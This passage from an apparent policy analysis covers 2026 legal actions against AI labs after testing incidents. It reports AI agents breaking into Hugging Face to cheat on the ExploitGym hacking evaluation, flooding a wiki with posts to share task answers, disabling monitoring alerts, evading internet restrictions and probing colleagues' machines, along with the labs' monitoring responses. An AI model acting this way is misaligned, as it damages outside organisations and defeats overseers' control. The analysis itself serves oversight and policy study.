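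| 21 July | | OpenAI says its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep its records and stop its advanced hacking tests | |
| August | | Meta makes a similar disclosure |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 20 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
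| 31 August | | Anthropic says it halted external cyber evaluations |
| 5 September | | OpenAI admits that it did not disclose the wiki incident |
| September | California announces a formal investigation | |
| 16 September | | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents |
| Late September | | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the industry | |
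| About 1 October | California subpoenas OpenAI | |
| Early October | | OpenAI reports that its agents could disable monitoring |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT | |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over its testing | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside evaluators |
| 18 November | Arizona opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies | |

No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier lab by early December.

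### The criminal investigations in Florida and Arizona

Florida's investigation followed a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that they would examine whether OpenAI had aided the crime. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime in Florida is as responsible as the person who commits it. OpenAI denied any responsibility and said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find online, according to Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (2026).

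Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts on three dates and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, so they may be interested in individuals as well as the company. They did not ask for test results. A lab that read these requests would have reason to review how it handles threats, but not to drop a cyber-range test or a biology trial.

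Florida's civil suit in June came closer to the worry about testing. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Uthmeier accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. An accusation of suppressing warnings depends on employees having given them, and is easier to prove if they did so in writing, so it could make a company regret that they did. Most of the other early legal pressure concerned ChatGPT's effect on its users. The New York subpoena covered advertising, health data, children and elderly users as well as internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026) reports that eight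 states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people.

Arizona's investigation could reach dangerous-capability tests more easily. Attorney General Kris Mayes said it concerned the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried. She named OpenAI but not the other companies or the banks her office had contacted. A month earlier, reporting on the banks' new restrictions found no bank that had suffered such an incident, so it is unclear what Mayes has found. A prosecutor who wanted to know whether a lab expected its agents to get into banks would probably ask for its cyber-range results. But the investigation was less than three weeks old in early December, so it cannot explain what labs did during the summer and autumn.

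### Who disclosed what, and how soon

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a very hard hacking evaluation, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately began messaging each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. They obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat on the evaluation.

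Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it told the public on 21 July. But OpenAI concedes that an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those messages, and OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations after repairing the affected system.

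California alleges that OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its August account, OpenAI says that its own alert led to the discovery and that it notified Hugging Face. The difference could matter in court because it bears on whether OpenAI was watching its agents.

Anthropic searched its old evaluation records, found three intrusions it had missed, and disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. This is the best evidence from 2026 against defensive ignorance, because a lab determined not to learn about its own liability would have left those records alone. Nobody outside the company seems to have known that its models were responsible. Meta made its own disclosure in August, after its two competitors' disclosures had made keeping quiet riskier.

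State law probably didn't compel any of this. Slabe cites an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, which concluded that the new state AI statutes arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incident reports. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue.

OpenAI was much slower to disclose the activity of its agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May and left about 17,000 posts, which they used to share answers to their tasks. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. Someone using OpenAI's office network in San Francisco was browsing the wiki by 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. Outside researchers first made the incident public on 4 September, more than ten weeks later, and OpenAI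 acknowledged it the following day.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as a research question to report in documents such as system cards. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it had handled the Hugging Face break-in through its ordinary security incident process, which led to disclosure within a day. A lab that can decide whether an event is research or a security incident can therefore decide how soon outsiders hear of it, much as OpenAI could decide that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Lawyers may not have prompted OpenAI to treat the wiki takeover as research. It did so before any state had asked about its hacking tests, and the incident involved vandalism rather than theft.

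OpenAI promised in its 16 September framework to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". In early October it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California soon used both findings against the company.

Less is publicly known about how labs notified the people affected. In early September, OpenAI was still notifying parties that its models had affected less significantly. California alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. When California served its subpoena, OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations but did not say how long that had taken.

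### Which tests and training runs stopped

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company said it needed the time to strengthen its research systems and gather more evidence that its models behaved well. It also moved staff into security and safety work.

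The runs resumed under stricter conditions. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the end of August, some research was resuming slowly and other work was waiting for upgrades.

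Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had just found that its evaluation environments were letting models into other organisations' computers, which was reason enough to halt the evaluations. The halt is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid learning how well its models could hack, especially since it also paused some training and gave METR's staff access to its internal systems in October.

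OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would halt the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. It also dropped a planned release. Halting training as well as testing, at considerable cost, fits a fear of another escape much better than defensive ignorance, which would lead a company to stop the tests but keep training and selling the model. The pause seems to have been temporary, since METR's November agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date.

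It is harder to know whether the resumed tests are as thorough as the old ones. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. The agents chiefly responsible were also using exceptionally high reasoning effort. Good elicitation requires hard tasks, persistence and few safeguards. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions.

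A lab could therefore make its hacking evaluations much safer by using its product settings and easier tasks, but the tests would then reveal less of what the model can do. OpenAI has not announced such a change, and says it will rely on better isolation and monitoring, and on training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. That training could also lower scores if models learned to give up on tasks that were very hard but possible.

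### The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to Altman on 3 August asking OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. This is a rare case of law-enforcement officials asking a lab to suspend a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI had begun stopping the runs two weeks earlier, and its August account did not mention the letter.

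The attorneys general treated testing without filters and finding warning signs as evidence of fault, though labs might regard both as good practice. They criticised OpenAI for running the agents without the filters it uses in its products, and quoted a commentator's summary of this as "no guardrails". They also argued that OpenAI was "on notice" of the danger, citing press reports that earlier tests had turned up warning signs. A lab's lawyers could read their letter as a reason to keep the filters on, or to record fewer warning signs.

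Alabama turned the letter into a formal demand on 20 August under its consumer-protection law, giving OpenAI until 14 September to answer sixteen requests. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) asks for all documents about the testing that led to the attack, all material on any use of ExploitGym, and the name of everyone at OpenAI who took part. Several requests quote OpenAI's blog post. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* says the company's public account of the incident became the basis for the demand.

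The subpoena covers every document under OpenAI's control, whoever prepared it and wherever it is. OpenAI must list the author, recipients, date and subject of each document it withholds as privileged. If it ran a secret test for its lawyers and withheld the records, the state would therefore still learn from this list that the test existed. OpenAI must also identify anyone who destroyed a relevant document and explain why.

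The eighth request is the most likely to change how employees behave. Under it, OpenAI has to identify every employee, officer or agent who has raised any concern about the safety or security of any model testing, with no limit on dates. The ninth covers the related documents. In their August letter, Alabama and the other states had also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, so the purpose is presumably to find witnesses. But OpenAI itself has to compile the list, which would include an engineer who once complained in a chat message about a sandbox. Some engineers would be glad to have their objections on record, but others would make their next complaint aloud instead of in writing.

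The Next Web points out that none of the requests in Alabama's subpoena mentions the state's consumers and that the subpoena lists no penalty for ignoring it, so OpenAI would have grounds to contest its scope.

The Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack did not originally prompt it. The commission brings civil cases and refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

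### California's complaint

California began a formal investigation in September and served its subpoena around the start of October. In announcing it, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers must keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release. On 16 November he filed a civil suit claiming that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. No court has ruled on either claim.

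The case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models had hacking skills and were unpredictable and sometimes deceptive, that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and that it had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state is thus using public warnings, the sort of candour that safety advocates ask of labs, as evidence that the company understood the risk.

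The state also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while it experiments with and trains its models. Labs routinely test models without safeguards to measure dangerous capabilities. In context, the state objects to removing safeguards without containing the models, and asks for safe testing rather than an end to testing.

The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The incidents may not all be alike. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Misaligned actions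 can be quite minor. For example, in a July post about an internal model, OpenAI described an agent that had no good reason to log in to other machines belonging to the employee it worked for, and that tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines. It is not publicly known whether the 80 include cases like that.

The incident count could discourage monitoring. A company with poor logs would have had fewer incidents to report, and OpenAI will presumably catch incidents with its new monitoring that it used to miss. If attorneys general treat the total as a measure of how dangerous a lab is, the lab that monitors most closely will seem the most dangerous. Arlen made a similar point about companies that police themselves.

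Yet the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general's office says it does not know the scope of the problem because of unanswered questions. OpenAI gave the state a number but withheld the details, and the state has used both facts against it. Full disclosure would have removed the accusation of withholding information, but it would also have given the state more material to support its other accusations.

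OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In those remarks, he did not address the charge that OpenAI withheld information. The state's allegations are one side of a dispute about how much a company must hand over, and companies often resist broad subpoenas.

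The money is probably a minor threat. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named OpenAI entities, the total would be at most $400,000, though other ways of counting violations could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices under court order. A judge could decide how OpenAI must contain its evaluations, and a badly written order might make some of them impractical.

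### Evidence for and against a chilling effect

OpenAI's August report suggests that legal pressure did not silence the company. OpenAI already used software to monitor many of its models' reasoning, but hadn't applied it to the evaluations behind the attack. It said publicly that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That comes close to admitting that it had a reasonable precaution available and didn't use it. OpenAI published the report six days after Alabama issued its subpoena, but it had already promised to give the report to government authorities, so they learned little from its publication that they would not have learned anyway.

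Astra received its Critical rating on 1 September, when fifteen states were already arguing that OpenAI had been on notice of the danger. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators are dated the same day as California's lawsuit, and it had been negotiating them since at least early October, when it was already under subpoena. OpenAI does not appear to have decided to learn less about the dangers of its models.

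The evidence on the other side mostly concerns disclosure. OpenAI kept the wiki incident from the public until others exposed it, and if California is right, it is still withholding details of many other incidents. Two of the people it dismissed in October say they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Legal caution could explain these facts, but so could embarrassment or the ordinary secrecy of a company with competitors. The wiki posts began and ended before the states took any interest in OpenAI's testing, so the company's silence about them had some other cause at first, though legal caution could have been a cause by August.

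Nobody has produced evidence that a lab cancelled or weakened a dangerous-capability evaluation to avoid creating proof against itself. Labs gave a plausible safety reason for the halts they announced. They would not have announced smaller changes, such as making fewer attempts or testing a version of the model that still refuses dangerous requests, and they can now cite the states' criticism of testing without filters as an excuse for such changes.

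### Why the causes can't yet be separated

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and Anthropic published the results of its search on 30 July, both before any state had made a demand about hacking tests. The states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. The companies' lawyers could no doubt foresee legal trouble, but an uncontrolled agent on someone else's servers is enough to explain why OpenAI stopped the runs.

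From August onwards, safety fears, publicity and legal fear all pushed labs in the same direction. OpenAI promised its disclosure framework the day after researchers exposed the wiki incident, which suggests that publicity mattered. Legal fear may have mattered too, since the framework came out two days after Alabama's deadline and OpenAI said it was consulting dozens of government agencies on the subject. Its staff may also have concluded that the old distinction between research and security had failed. Any of these motives would have led OpenAI to publish a framework in September, and probably much the same one.

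Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can't isolate the effect of the law, because the two companies differed in many other ways. OpenAI faced far more public legal action, so if legal fear were driving events, it should have become noticeably more guarded. Anthropic did give METR broader access than OpenAI gave its evaluators. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had built its reputation on safety, and OpenAI had the worse accident to explain.

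The effect of criminal law is even harder to isolate, because most of the year's legal action was civil. Florida's criminal investigation concerns conversations with a gunman, and its subpoena did not cover capability tests. Arizona's is the first known to concern AI agents getting into other organisations' systems. It began two days after California's complaint and after almost everything else in the table. System cards take time to prepare, and those for the main models of 2026 were all published before either action began. If OpenAI's lawyers have since advised it to test differently, attorney–client privilege protects that advice, and the company can describe the new tests in its next system card without mentioning the advice.
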